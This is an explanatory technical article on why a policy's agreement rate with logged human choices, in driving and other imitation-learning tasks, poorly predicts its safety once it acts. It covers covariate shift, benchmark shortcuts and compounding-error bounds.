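# Why agreement with observed human choices poorly predicts safety once an agent acts

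## What agreement measures, and what changes when the agent acts

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task, such as driving a car, guiding a robot arm, treating patients or processing a queue of files, from records of a person doing it. A log stores what the person could observe and what they did, and a training algorithm fits a model that predicts their actions from what they could observe. Developers usually test the model by holding back part of the log and counting how often the model's choice matches the person's. A high count is good evidence that the model predicts the person, but it doesn't show whether the model can safely take the person's place. Once it does, the model is an agent, a program whose actions take effect, and those actions help to determine the situations it meets next.

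### The terms, with a car as the example

Suppose an engineer wants a car to steer like a particular driver. A camera behind the windscreen takes twenty pictures a second, and a log pairs each picture with the angle of the steering wheel at that moment. The agent's *policy* is the rule that turns what it observes into an action, in this case a picture into a steering angle. *Behaviour cloning* means training a policy to predict the human's recorded actions from the recorded observations. Santana (2025) describes the usual method in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*. The recorded drives are split into separate pairs of observation and action, the pairs are shuffled, and the policy is adjusted until its outputs are close to the human's. Shuffling removes the record of which picture followed from which turn of the wheel.

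The *agreement rate* is the share of recorded decisions on which the agent picks the action the human picked. Steering angles vary continuously, so the engineer has to choose a tolerance, say one degree either way. Ten hours of held-back driving contain 720,000 decisions, and a policy that steers within one degree of the driver's angle on 712,800 of them has an agreement rate of 99 percent.

The *horizon*, written T, is the number of successive decisions in one run. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) describes a policy that steers a simulated car twenty times a second, and gives T = 72,000 for one hour. If the engineer's car kept up 99 percent agreement, it would depart from the driver's choice 720 times in that hour. Most of those departures would be trivial, a degree or two for a twentieth of a second. However, it is doubtful that the rate would hold.

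Agreement with logged human choices may not hold once the agent acts, because the *state distribution* changes. This is how often each situation occurs when a given policy, human or machine, is in charge. A careful driver keeps to the middle of the lane, so nearly all the pictures in the log show the road from there. A policy that turns slightly too little on right-hand bends will sometimes be further left, and will see pictures that are rare in the log or absent from it. A difference between the inputs an agent learned from and those it meets in use is called *covariate shift*, and here the agent's own actions cause it. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, give the standard example of where this can lead, in which a minor error in lane centring builds up until the car leaves the drivable area.

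Two kinds of test follow from this. *Open-loop evaluation* scores an agent on recorded situations, where its answers have no effect on what comes next. *Closed-loop evaluation* scores it while its own actions determine the situations it meets. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey of learned driving systems, trace much of the disagreement between the two to the state distribution: the open-loop score comes from the expert's, the closed-loop score from the policy's own. The difference is easy to see in symbols. Let d_human(s) and d_agent(s) stand for how often situation s occurs under each driver. Then, in a simplified version of the notation of Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*:

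agreement rate = Σ d_human(s) × match(s)

expected cost of one run = T × Σ d_agent(s) × cost(s)

Here match(s) is the chance that the agent picks the human's action in situation s, and cost(s) is the harm the agent's action does there. The engineer can calculate the first line from the log. The second line is the one that matters for safety. It weights the situations differently, measures harm instead of mismatch, and adds up that harm over the whole run.

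For some jobs, the weights don't change. A program that reads a fixed stack of X-rays sees the same X-rays whatever it answers, so d_human and d_agent are the same, and its rate of agreement with a radiologist on a fair sample holds for the rest of the stack. This doesn't show that the radiologist was right. When an answer alters the next input, d_human and d_agent can differ, and the agreement rate may not hold.

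Robotics also uses "open-loop" to describe how a robot moves. Many robot policies predict a short sequence of actions and carry out several of them before looking at the scene again. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, call this open-loop execution and report that leading systems run this way for as long as half a second to a second. From here on, "open-loop" refers only to evaluation. A test of a robot that moves for half a second without looking is still closed-loop if the robot's movements change what it sees afterwards.

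### A better score and a worse driver

In *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025), Goff, Hogan and colleagues at comma.ai, a driver-assistance software company, ran an experiment very similar to the engineer's. They compared three steering policies. One learned only from human driving logs. The other two practised in simulators built from real driving footage, so their training included situations that their own steering had produced.

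On 1,500 held-out stretches of human driving, the policy trained only on logs came closest to the human path, with an average error of 0.361, compared with 0.369 and 0.394 for the other two policies. Goff and colleagues then put all three in a separate driving simulator, started the car slightly offset from its usual place in the lane, and checked whether it settled into the position a human driver would take. The log-only policy passed 5 of 24 tests, while the other two passed all 24. The log-only policy also completed 8 of 20 lane changes, while the other two completed 20 and 19.

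Some of the log-only policy's failures may come from differences between simulator images and camera footage, though the policies that passed saw the same simulator images. The differences in logged error are also small, but anyone choosing by logged error alone would have picked the only one of the three policies that could not reliably hold its lane.

### ALVINN, 1989

The problem dates back to the first learned driving systems. *ALVINN* (1989) describes a small neural network that Dean Pomerleau built at Carnegie Mellon University to steer a converted Chevrolet van. The network took in a coarse camera image and readings from a laser range finder, then chose one of 45 steering options, from sharp left to sharp right. This first version learned from 1,200 computer-generated road images, each labelled with the turn that would bring the van back to the centre, rather than by copying a person.

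Pomerleau tested the network on new artificial pictures, where it came within two steps of the correct turn about 90 percent of the time. In the next test, which he called "more informative", the network drove several miles along a simulated road without straying. It then steered the real van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second. One likely reason 90 percent accuracy on the pictures was enough is that the program that drew the training pictures varied the van's position relative to the road centre, so the network was also trained to steer back from the side.

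A human driver supplies very little practice at recovering from mistakes. Pomerleau, who already planned to train on real driving, warned in his 1989 report that the network would need examples of returning to the road centre after a mistake, as well as examples of accurate driving. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) credits that report with the first observation of covariate shift caused by an imitator's own actions.

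When the next version did learn from a human driver, the predicted problem appeared. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* explains that the driver kept to the middle of the road, so the network never saw a misaligned view. The driver's log therefore contained almost nothing about recovery, and a network could reproduce it faithfully without learning how to return to the middle. Pomerleau used software to create the missing views. It shifted and rotated each camera image to make 14 extra ones, as if the van stood up to 1.25 metres to the side or pointed up to six degrees off, and adjusted the steering direction for each to bring the van back on course. With these additions, the network learned a road in about five minutes and could drive at up to 20 miles per hour.

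### Three things a log cannot show by itself

Guan and colleagues note that replaying a log cannot by itself establish how an agent recovers, how it interacts with others, how its errors compound, or whether a different safe path would have been preferable. From replay alone, someone deciding whether to let the agent act cannot know how it would behave in situations only it would create, why the human chose as they did, or what an action nobody took would have caused.

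The driver in the example never lets the car come within half a metre of the kerb, so the log contains no images from there. Once the policy has drifted that close, its agreement rate does not predict which way it will steer. The log lacks *coverage* of this situation, where coverage is the degree to which the log contains the situations and actions that the agent would produce. More hours of the same careful driving add little coverage, and a longer horizon gives small errors more time to carry the car into situations the log does not cover.

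The data also omit the human's reasons. Suppose a driver steers around a certain puddle because she remembers the pothole underneath. The camera records only the water, and a policy that learns to avoid puddles will match her choices on that road but swerve unnecessarily on others. Demonstrators often rely on information that no sensor stores. Zeng and colleagues point out that even people who try not to will draw on earlier observations, preferences and other unrecorded information.

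Even when a policy can observe every cause of the human's choices, it can learn to rely on something that merely accompanies those causes, an error known as *causal confusion*. Pomerleau found a clear case when he trained a network to drive on a dirt road with indistinct edges and a ditch along the right side. The network drove well in the original direction but swerved from side to side in the other, where the ditch was on its left. When Pomerleau examined the network's internal connections, he found only weak detectors for the road itself; the network had been steering mainly by the ditch. Held-out images from the original direction would not have revealed this, because the ditch was in the same place in all of them.

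The log also lacks the outcomes of actions nobody took. On a narrow bridge, the driver pulled over to the right for an oncoming lorry, where the policy would have held its line. This counts as a disagreement, but the log can't show whether the lorry would have moved over, and so whether the disagreement was harmless or fatal. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial on learning from fixed data, treats such "what if" questions as the core difficulty, because a policy must act differently from the people in the log to do better than them, and the data are thinnest where it does.

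A simulator built from logged driving may still not show how other people would respond to the agent's actions. One of the comma.ai simulators redraws recorded scenes from wherever the policy has steered the car, but Goff and colleagues note that it treats the rest of the scene as fixed, although a real driver might react to a car swerving towards them. A mediocre agreement rate also does not prove that a policy is dangerous, because a recorded path is what one driver did on one occasion, and a policy that departs from it may be just as safe or safer.

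Failure is not inevitable. The policy in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* drove for hours with no collision and no human help, both on routes it had trained on and on new ones. However, the roads were simulated and had no other traffic, and the result is the developer's own observation, without measured rates. Spencer and colleagues found that plain behaviour cloning did very well on the benchmarks then in common use, and concluded that the benchmarks were too easy to expose the problem. Both results fit the idea that imitation may be enough if the agent seldom leaves the situations in the log or can easily return to them. The agreement rate alone does not show whether a task meets either condition.

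### "Safe enough to act" as a measurable claim

A safety claim needs to set a maximum rate of harmful outcomes, per run, mile or patient, under stated conditions. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) says that the manufacturer of an automated car must, at a minimum, demonstrate that its accident rate is below a required bound. To match the average driver in Germany, that bound would be 10⁻⁵ per hour, or one accident in 100,000 hours.

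Applying that number to the steering example shows that an agreement rate reveals little about whether a policy is safe. At twenty decisions a second, 100,000 hours contain 7.2 billion decisions. A policy that differs from the driver once in every hundred decisions, always by a harmless degree or two, could meet the bound. If a policy differs only once in a hundred million decisions but crashes each time, it has about 72 times the permitted number of accidents, even though its agreement rate is 99.999999 percent.

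Harms also differ in severity. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) therefore multiplies the probability of a crash in each traffic scenario by the severity of the crash and by exposure, which is how often the scenario occurs, then adds the results for all the scenarios in which the vehicle may operate. Regulators can compare the total with a benchmark such as the positive risk balance, which requires a lower risk of injury and death than that of a state-of-the-art vehicle with a human driver. The exposure term may be unreliable because it is a state distribution, and frequencies counted from human driving may not hold for an agent that follows more closely or hesitates at junctions.

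The checks on such an agent have a natural order, from those that need only the log to those that put people near the machine. The first is to break down the agreement score to see which decisions it counts and how many of them were easy. The next steps are to estimate how fast small errors could grow over the horizon and to test whether the policy responds to the human's reasons. *Off-policy evaluation*, which uses data collected under one policy to estimate how well another would do, is about the most that can be done with the log alone. Comparisons between logged scores and real performance in driving, robot arms and software agents then indicate how far such results can be trusted. After that the agent has to run, first in simulation, then in *shadow running*, where it proposes actions on live inputs while a human or another system acts, and then under supervision. The next step is to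 examine records of crashes and of *disengagements*, the events in which automated driving switches off and a human takes over during a test. The decision about how much autonomy to allow comes last.

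## Checking what an agreement score is made of

An agreement rate is an average over every decision in the log, and the log alone is enough to break it down. The first step is to sort the recorded decisions by how much harm a wrong choice could do and then see where the agent's disagreements fall.

### Two agents and fifty hazards

In a hypothetical log of 10,000 decisions, a driver braked in all 50 hazardous situations and carried on in the other 9,950. Agent A drives through all 50 hazards and brakes needlessly 50 times. Agent B brakes for every hazard but also brakes needlessly 300 times.

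| | All 10,000 decisions | 50 hazardous | 9,950 routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 99% | 0% | 99.5% |
| Agent B | 97% | 100% | 97.0% |
| A rule that never brakes | 99.5% | 0% | 100% |

Agent A has a higher agreement rate than Agent B, even though it fails to brake for any hazard. The rule that never brakes has a higher rate still, because hazards make up half a percent of the log and missing all of them lowers the rate by only half a percentage point.

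Real logs can contain a smaller share of difficult situations than this. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) searched 6.39 million miles of driving logs from the robotaxi company Waymo for rare and difficult situations, such as debris in the road or a pedestrian stepping out in poor visibility. An automated search kept 6,888 miles, and human reviewers rejected about 70 percent of those, which left roughly 0.03 percent of the total. At that rate, a log of 10,000 decisions would contain about three from such situations.

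The agreement rate also counts every disagreement equally. If a missed hazard does k times the harm of a needless stop, Agent A's total harm is 50k + 50 and Agent B's is 300, so A is more harmful when k is above 5. Needless hard braking can cause a rear-end collision, but few people would consider missing a pedestrian only five times as harmful.

The auditor has to choose k, and a mild choice can hide the problem. In Xu and colleagues' project, raters start each planned path at ten points, then deduct two for a safety, legality or reaction-time fault and one for needless braking or inefficiency. With those weights, Agent A would lose 150 points and Agent B 300. The scale is meant for comparing paths within a difficult scene, where raters can deduct more for severe combinations of faults. It would be a poor measure of total harm over a whole log.

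Distance from the human's path has the same defect as a count of disagreements. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) give the example of a car merging on a motorway. Merges to the left and right can have the same distance error, even though one is safe and the other hits a car in the next lane.

### What no errors in fifty can show

Agent B made no mistakes on the hazards, but 50 is a small number. Suppose its true error rate on hazards is p and the cases are independent. The chance of seeing no errors in n cases is then (1 − p)ⁿ, and the 95 percent upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

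(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small

If an agent makes no errors on 50 hazardous cases, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its error rate in such cases is about 6 percent (5.8 if calculated exactly). An agent that misses one hazard in 17 would still get through a test of 50 without a mistake about one time in twenty. Lowering the limit to 0.1 percent takes 3,000 hazards with no errors. That requires a log of 600,000 decisions if 0.5 percent of them are hazardous, or ten million if 0.03 percent are. For the same reason, demonstrating a low crash rate on the road takes many miles of driving.

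Even 6 percent is too optimistic if the cases are related. At twenty decisions a second, 50 hazardous decisions could all come from two and a half seconds of a single near miss, so the engineer should count incidents rather than camera frames.

A driving model's agreement score covers only the hazards that human drivers met, in the way they met them. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested a driving model on 273 logged moments with a stationary object somewhere ahead. Most of the objects were cars parked at the kerb, and none required braking. Only 2.5 percent of the model's planned paths entered the space the object occupied. In simulated scenes with an obstacle in the car's own lane, 58.1 percent did. Cercola and colleagues point out that logs seldom contain such scenes because people avoid them.

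### When the human's action is a poor standard

The recorded action may be only one of several good ones. A driver behind a slow lorry, for example, could follow it or overtake it. To account for this, Xu and colleagues asked trained raters to score three possible paths for each difficult moment from 0 to 10, with at least one path acceptable. A planner gets the score of the best path it stays close to, and the score falls as it moves away from that path.

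Across 19 planners submitted by outside teams, closeness to the recorded path was only mildly related to the raters' score. One planner was among the closest to the recorded path but scored well below most of the others. In another case, the raters' paths either kept to the lane or changed lanes, and the planner chose a fast path between the two and received the minimum score. Such a path is never far from an acceptable one, so an average distance would make it look better than it is.

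The human can also be wrong. If the driver in the log had missed 5 of the 50 hazards, an agent that copied her mistakes would match her on all 50, while an agent that braked every time would match her on at most 45. To correct for this, other people can review the hazardous cases and label the right action or actions without reference to what the driver did.

An easier option is to exclude doubtful cases. *NAVSIM* (2024), a driving benchmark built from recorded scenes, leaves out any scene where the human's path scores below 80 out of 100. This removes faulty labels and guarantees that each remaining scene has an acceptable solution, but it may also remove scenes that the human drove badly because they were hard.

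### Planners that could not see the road

In real tests, the counterpart of the rule that never brakes is a *blind baseline*, an agent that isn't given information the task obviously requires. If it scores well, the test doesn't require that information, so a good score from any other agent is weak evidence that the agent uses it.

*Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) applies this check to nuScenes, a public collection of about 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. Planners tested on nuScenes propose a path for the next three seconds. The usual scores are the average distance from the human's path and the share of planned paths that would hit another road user. A small network built for the paper used no cameras or laser scanner. It received only the car's recent path, speed and acceleration, and a command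 to go left, right or straight. Its paths were on average 0.29 metres from the human's, against 0.37 for VAD, a leading planner that uses cameras.

VAD had the lower collision rate, 0.14 percent against 0.19, but Zhai and colleagues note that the difference was two or three of 4,819 samples. The collision check was also crude. It divided the scene into half-metre squares and flagged about 2 percent of the human drivers' paths as collisions, although the drivers had hit nothing.

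In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) made the test stricter by removing the car's recent path from the inputs. They objected that this path came from the human driver and so might give away part of the answer. Their blind network, Ego-MLP, received only the car's current motion and the command. They used the same code to score Ego-MLP, VAD and UniAD, another leading camera-based planner. The versions of VAD and UniAD they scored also received the car's motion. They added a new measure, the share of planned paths that cross the edge of the road.

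| Planner | Average distance from human path | Collisions | Crosses road edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego-MLP, no cameras | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| VAD, blank images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| Straight on at current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |

On the two established measures, Ego-MLP matched planners that used data about the car's surroundings. One reason is that 73.9 percent of the data is driving straight ahead, where the car's present motion is nearly enough to predict its path for the next three seconds. The command also helped. According to Zhai and colleagues, it was set to "left" or "right" when the human driver later moved more than two metres to that side, so it was derived from the path the planner had to predict.

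Ego-MLP shows that the test was easy, but not whether the other planners relied on their cameras. In the blank-image row, VAD could no longer detect any objects, yet its path error rose by only nine centimetres. When Li and colleagues kept the images and halved the speed reading, the error rose to 3.19 metres. Planners built on language models can have the same weakness. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained one without images, and its planning scores matched or beat those of the full version.

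The road-edge measure separated Ego-MLP from UniAD and, less clearly, from VAD. But a model can also score well on it by hardly moving the car, which then seldom leaves the road. This is why VAD's road-edge rate improved to 1.23 percent when Li and colleagues set its speed reading to zero.

### How the benchmarks responded

NAVSIM corrects several of these faults. On the unfiltered recordings, a rule that held speed and direction constant scored 79 out of 100, and human drivers scored 91. NAVSIM removes the scenes that this rule could handle, which lowered the rule's score to 22 and raised the human score to 95. It takes the navigation command from the map instead of the human's future path. Instead of measuring distance from the human's path, it simulates the planned path for four seconds and scores the results, and a scene scores zero if the planner causes a collision with another road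 user. With these changes, a blind network like Ego-MLP scored 65.6, and every planner with sensors scored above 83.

Harder scenes alone can make agreement scores more informative. On the more varied driving in *DriveE2E* (2025), Zhai and colleagues' blind network had the largest path error of the planners tested and drove worst in closed-loop evaluation. *DriveE2E* reasonably concludes that recorded tests keep some value when the scenes are difficult enough.

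However, a filter removes only the shortcuts its designers tested for. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) took a planner that scored 93.7 on NAVSIM and replaced its camera input with stored impressions of earlier drives past the same spot. These could convey the road layout and where traffic tends to be heavy, but not the cars, pedestrians or lights in front of the car. The planner still scored 91.1 without that information. Löwens and colleagues found that the car's initial speed and acceleration often showed that the human was already braking, and over four seconds the planner could simply keep braking.

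They repeated the comparison on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark with longer routes that start from a standstill. The planner completed 30.5 percent of routes with cameras and 9.5 percent from memory. The older blind network from Zhai and colleagues completed none.

### Agreement between people as a yardstick

If a perfect score is the wrong target, the rate at which two people agree can be a more realistic one. *EvoCowork* (2026), a test of office software agents, uses a procedure that would suit most logs. Two raters judge each item independently and submit their decisions before seeing each other's, and a third settles any disagreement. To set a target for an agent, the two people should also have the same information as the agent.

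An agent's agreement rate is easier to interpret alongside the rate at which people agree with each other, but an agent rate above the human one needs careful interpretation. In *PsychAgent* (2026), two people who scored simulated counselling gave the same score 74.2 percent of the time. A language model matched the first rater 78.7 percent of the time and the second 90.3 percent. The model scored much like the second rater, which is not evidence that the second rater was right.

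Some agreement is luck. Two drivers who each braked at random on half a percent of decisions would agree 99 percent of the time. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the most that was possible:

corrected agreement = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

Agent A scores about zero by this formula and Agent B about 0.24, which reverses their ranking. The correction can be large for people as well. On one task in *RealityBench* (2026), human raters agreed 88 percent of the time but scored 0.53 on a related measure that corrects for chance agreement.

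The size of the disagreements matters too. *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026) reports that a group of experts gave the same overall rating in 42 percent of comparisons and came within one point in 94 percent. An agent that also matched exactly in 42 percent of comparisons, but was off by three points when it disagreed, would be a much worse judge.

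An agent's agreement score should be compared with a trivial rule's score as well as the human score, because the human score can itself be low. In *Social Signal Bench* (2026), trained people listened to recorded speech for signs such as hesitation. They scored 40.6 on average against reference labels from other annotators, who could see the video. Giving every clip the same two labels scored 36.2, and the margin of error on the difference included zero, so an agent could come close to "human level" on that task without listening.

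None of these refinements makes agreement a measure of harm. Suppose a second driver reviews the log of 10,000 decisions and differs from the first on 300, all routine moments when she would have braked out of caution, so the two agree 97 percent of the time. Agent A agrees with the first driver 99 percent of the time, more often than the second driver does, but would still drive through every hazard. High agreement can also come from a shared mistake. If both drivers learned to ignore the same blind junction, they will agree about it perfectly, and so will an agent trained on either of them.

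## Estimating how small errors grow over a run

An agent that disagrees with the human once in a thousand recorded decisions may make mistakes far more often when it acts. One mistake can take it into situations where further mistakes are more likely, so total error grows faster than the number of decisions, which is called *compounding error*. How much the error grows depends mainly on the length of the run and on whether the agent can undo a mistake.

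### Two agents with the same score

Suppose a car makes 100 decisions in a run, so T = 100. It can be in only two places, its lane or the grass verge. The human driver never leaves the lane. When the agent is in the lane, it picks the human's action 99.9 percent of the time and otherwise steers onto the verge. The log has no pictures taken from the verge, so the agent never learned to steer back, and it stays there until the run ends. Each step that ends with the car on the verge counts as one bad step.

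The error rate on the log is e = 0.001. The chance that the car is still in its lane after t decisions is (1 − e)ᵗ, which gives:

expected bad steps = Σ [1 − (1 − e)ᵗ], for t from 1 to T

For T = 100, the sum is 4.9 bad steps. Another agent that makes the same mistakes but steers back at once has only Te = 0.1 bad steps. Both agents have an agreement rate of 99.9 percent, because they differ only on the verge, where the human never went.

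| Decisions in a run | Steers back at once | Stays on the verge | T²e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

Doubling the run from 100 to 200 decisions doubles the number of bad steps for an agent that recovers from its mistakes and nearly quadruples it for one that doesn't.

### Where T²e comes from

The last column is a general upper limit that Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved. It applies to any task in which each step costs between 0 and 1. One way to derive it is to imagine the human and the agent starting in the same situation and having the same luck:

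1. Until they first disagree, they pass through the same situations. The first disagreement therefore happens somewhere the human also goes, and the error rate from the log applies there.
2. The chance that the first disagreement comes at step t is at most the error rate at that step. Adding up all T steps, the chance of any disagreement during the run is at most Te, where e is the average error rate.
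3. After the first disagreement, the log is no guide. In the worst case, every remaining step costs 1 more than it would have cost the human, and there are at most T of them.
4. The expected extra cost is therefore at most Te × T = T²e.

In the example, the limit is 10 but the true figure is 4.9, because the mistakes are spread evenly and, on average, only about half the run remains after one occurs. Now suppose the agent steers onto the verge at the very first decision in 10 percent of runs and otherwise never makes a mistake in the lane. The expected total rises to 0.1 × 100 = 10, exactly the limit, but the average error rate is still 0.001 because an agreement rate doesn't depend on when in a run the mistakes happen.

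Small errors also grow in tasks that don't involve a vehicle. Ross and colleagues cite an example from Kääriäinen (2006) in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. It is trained on the correct previous items, but in use it has to rely on its own predictions. By their formula, an error rate of 0.1 percent in training leads to about 4.7 mistakes in a sequence of 100.

For fast control over long runs, T²e is too loose to be a useful guarantee. At 72,000 decisions an hour, keeping this limit below one bad step per hour would require no more than one disagreement in about five billion decisions. By the 3/n rule for error-free tests, the engineer would need 216,000 hours of held-back driving with no disagreements, even if every decision were independent. An agent with a higher disagreement rate could still be safe, because the limit assumes that every step after the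 first mistake is also bad.

### Counting mistakes where the agent makes them

The limit can be tighter if the error rate e is measured in the situations the agent itself reaches. Ross and colleagues prove that the extra cost over a run of T steps is then at most uTe, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the run if the human takes over straight afterwards. The smaller u is, the more *recoverable* the task.

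For each step t, the proof compares a run in which the agent makes the first t decisions and the human makes the rest with a run in which the human takes over one decision earlier. The two runs differ only in who acts at step t. If the agent and the human would choose the same action there, the costs are equal. Otherwise, they differ by at most u. Adding up these differences over all T steps gives a bound of uTe.

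A human could steer back from the verge at once, so u = 1. The agent that stays there averages 4.9 wrong decisions per run of 100, so its error rate on its own situations is 4.9 percent, compared with 0.1 percent on the log. The limit is 1 × 100 × 0.049 = 4.9, which equals its expected number of wrong decisions. If the verge were a cliff, nobody could undo the mistake, and u could be as large as T.

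A small u means only that a competent person could recover. The agent's ability to recover affects e, and measuring e requires running the agent and asking a person what they would have done in the situations it reached.

Spencer and colleagues connect this limit to the log through a number C, the largest factor by which any situation is more common under the agent than under the human. If d_agent(s) is never more than C × d_human(s), the agent's error rate on its own situations is at most C times its error rate on the log. Putting Ce in place of e in the previous limit gives TCue. Since T²e still holds:

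extra cost ≤ min(TCue, T²e), with e from the human's situations

Suppose the human sometimes drove on the verge, and no situation is more than 30 times as common under the agent as under the human. With u = 1, T = 100 and e = 0.001, the limit falls from 10 to 3. If the human never drove there, C is infinite and only the T²e limit remains. C therefore measures coverage, but it can't be calculated from the log alone, because d_agent is unknown until the agent runs. An engineer can still look for plausible situations that the log lacks, since one is enough to make C infinite. Spencer and colleagues suspect that C is finite in many real applications.

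It matters whose situations the error rate comes from, and the literature is inconsistent on this. Ross and colleagues' 2011 statement of the T²e theorem uses the expert's situations. Spencer and colleagues restate it with the learner's, apparently a misprint, since their own combined limit uses the recorded demonstrations. The altered version is also true, because u can't exceed T, but someone who has only a log can't use it.

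### When longer runs need not be worse

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that much of the weakness of behaviour cloning in the T² result comes from how the training counts errors. For more than a decade, many researchers had thought the weakness was basic to the method. Counting mismatches treats each decision as right or wrong, whereas the *log loss* is the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability that the policy gave to the human's action. Policies that gave that action 51 percent and 99 percent would both count as agreeing, but their log losses are 0.67 and 0.01. If the agent picks its actions at random according to those probabilities, the first policy departs from the human about half the time.

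Adding up log losses over a run is the same as multiplying the probabilities, so training on log loss selects the policy that makes the complete recorded runs most likely. Standard statistical theory then limits how far the policy's runs can differ from the human's, and the limit depends on the number of recorded runs, not their length. For a human who always acts the same way in the same situation, the result is:

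extra cost ≤ 8R × ln(2N/δ) / n

Here n is the number of recorded runs, N is the number of candidate policies, δ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and R is the largest possible total cost of a run. The horizon doesn't appear in the bound. Suppose the only cost is a crash, which ends the run, so R = 1. With a million candidate policies and δ = 5 percent, 14,000 recorded runs limit the extra risk to one crash in a hundred runs, whether a run has 100 decisions or 72,000. Limiting it to one crash in 100,000 runs would take 14 million recorded runs.

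The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- **The candidate policies include the human's.** Otherwise, no amount of data removes the last of the error.
- **The total cost of a run has a fixed ceiling.** If every step can add a cost of 1, then R = T and the limit grows in proportion to the horizon, though still not with its square.
- **The policy uses the same parameters at every step**, as a single neural network does. With a separate rule for each step, the number of candidates grows so fast that the missing factor of T comes back.

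The result is weaker still when the human's choices vary. The error then shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many runs.

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by training networks to copy other networks. Longer runs did not make the copies noticeably worse at controlling a simulated walking figure or playing the Atari game *Beamrider*. They did make the copies worse at closing brackets in the right order, because longer strings required a more complex expert. Each copy had the same architecture as its expert, which guaranteed that a perfect copy was possible. There is no such guarantee when a model copies a person, who may act on information the model lacks, such as a memory of the last junction or the sound of a siren that no microphone recorded.

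### Why an agreement rate does not inherit the guarantee

The log-loss result applies to a training method under stated conditions. A policy trained by any method could have an agreement rate of 99.9 percent, and that rate averages over individual decisions, while the proof depends on complete runs. Foster and colleagues show that converting an average error rate into a performance loss still introduces a factor of T in the worst case.

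However, their proof suggests a better score, which the engineer can calculate from the same log. This is the share of held-out runs in which the agent would have differed from the human at least once. Suppose 1,000 runs of 100 decisions each contain 100 disagreements in total. The agreement rate is 99.9 percent regardless of how the disagreements are distributed. But the agent departs from the human in 0.1 percent of runs if all 100 are in one run, and in 10 percent if they are in 100 different runs. The agent can't reach a new situation until it departs from the human, so the extra cost is at most R times this share. With R = 1, the extra crash rate is at most 0.1 percent in the first case and 10 percent in the second, before allowing for sampling error.

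High agreement with observed human choices can be enough for short tasks. If a software agent closes each file in five decisions and agrees with the clerk on 99.9 percent of them, at most 0.5 percent of its files can contain a decision that differs from the clerk's. The same score is useless for an hour of steering, because almost every run will contain at least one such difference.

### Policies that cannot copy the human

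In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) studied cases where no candidate policy matches the human, both for language models and for imitation in general. This happens when the policy is too small, or when the human relied on earlier events and the policy is given only the present one.

Even if the candidates include a policy whose complete runs are close to the human's, log loss may not select it. Rohatgi and colleagues construct cases in which the selected policy's distance from the human grows in proportion to the horizon, until it is about as large as it can be. They prove that any training objective that adds up a loss for each step can suffer the same growth. A known statistical method avoids it in principle, but takes too much computation to be practical. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, they show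 that no efficient method can do much better for one simple family of models.

Faulty records can also make the error depend on the horizon again. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) gives an example in which some of the expert's recorded actions are corrupted. The gap between the agent's runs and the expert's can then be larger than one would estimate from the corrupted data, by a factor that grows with the horizon.

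So the optimistic result is much stronger for an agent that copies another program from a clean log than for one that copies a busy nurse from an incomplete chart.

### Steering angles and other continuous actions

The results so far assume that the agent matches the human exactly on most decisions. That is reasonable for "approve" or "reject", but not for a steering angle. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a learner can come arbitrarily close to a smooth human policy and still almost never match it exactly. Errors within the engineer's tolerance count as agreement, but they can still grow.

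A simplified version of their argument shows how. Suppose a vehicle's sideways position changes like this:

next position = ±1.1 × position + correction

The sign depends on the vehicle and isn't given to the agent. The recorded driver was always at position 0, so the log is the same for either sign. No correction that is a fixed multiple of position works for both. For example, a correction of −1.1 × position returns a vehicle with the plus sign to the centre in one step, but it moves one with the minus sign to −2.2 times its previous position, so an error of one millimetre grows to more than 2.5 metres in ten steps.

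This toy vehicle would drift off even without the agent. The main result of Simchowitz and colleagues is more surprising because it concerns systems that settle down after a disturbance, both when left alone and when the expert controls them. For some of these systems, the error in use of any smooth policy without elaborate randomness can grow like 1.05ᵀ over T steps, up to a ceiling, which is a factor of about 130 after 100 steps. If the system may be unstable, the growth can reach 2ᵀ for any method that learns only from the expert's runs.

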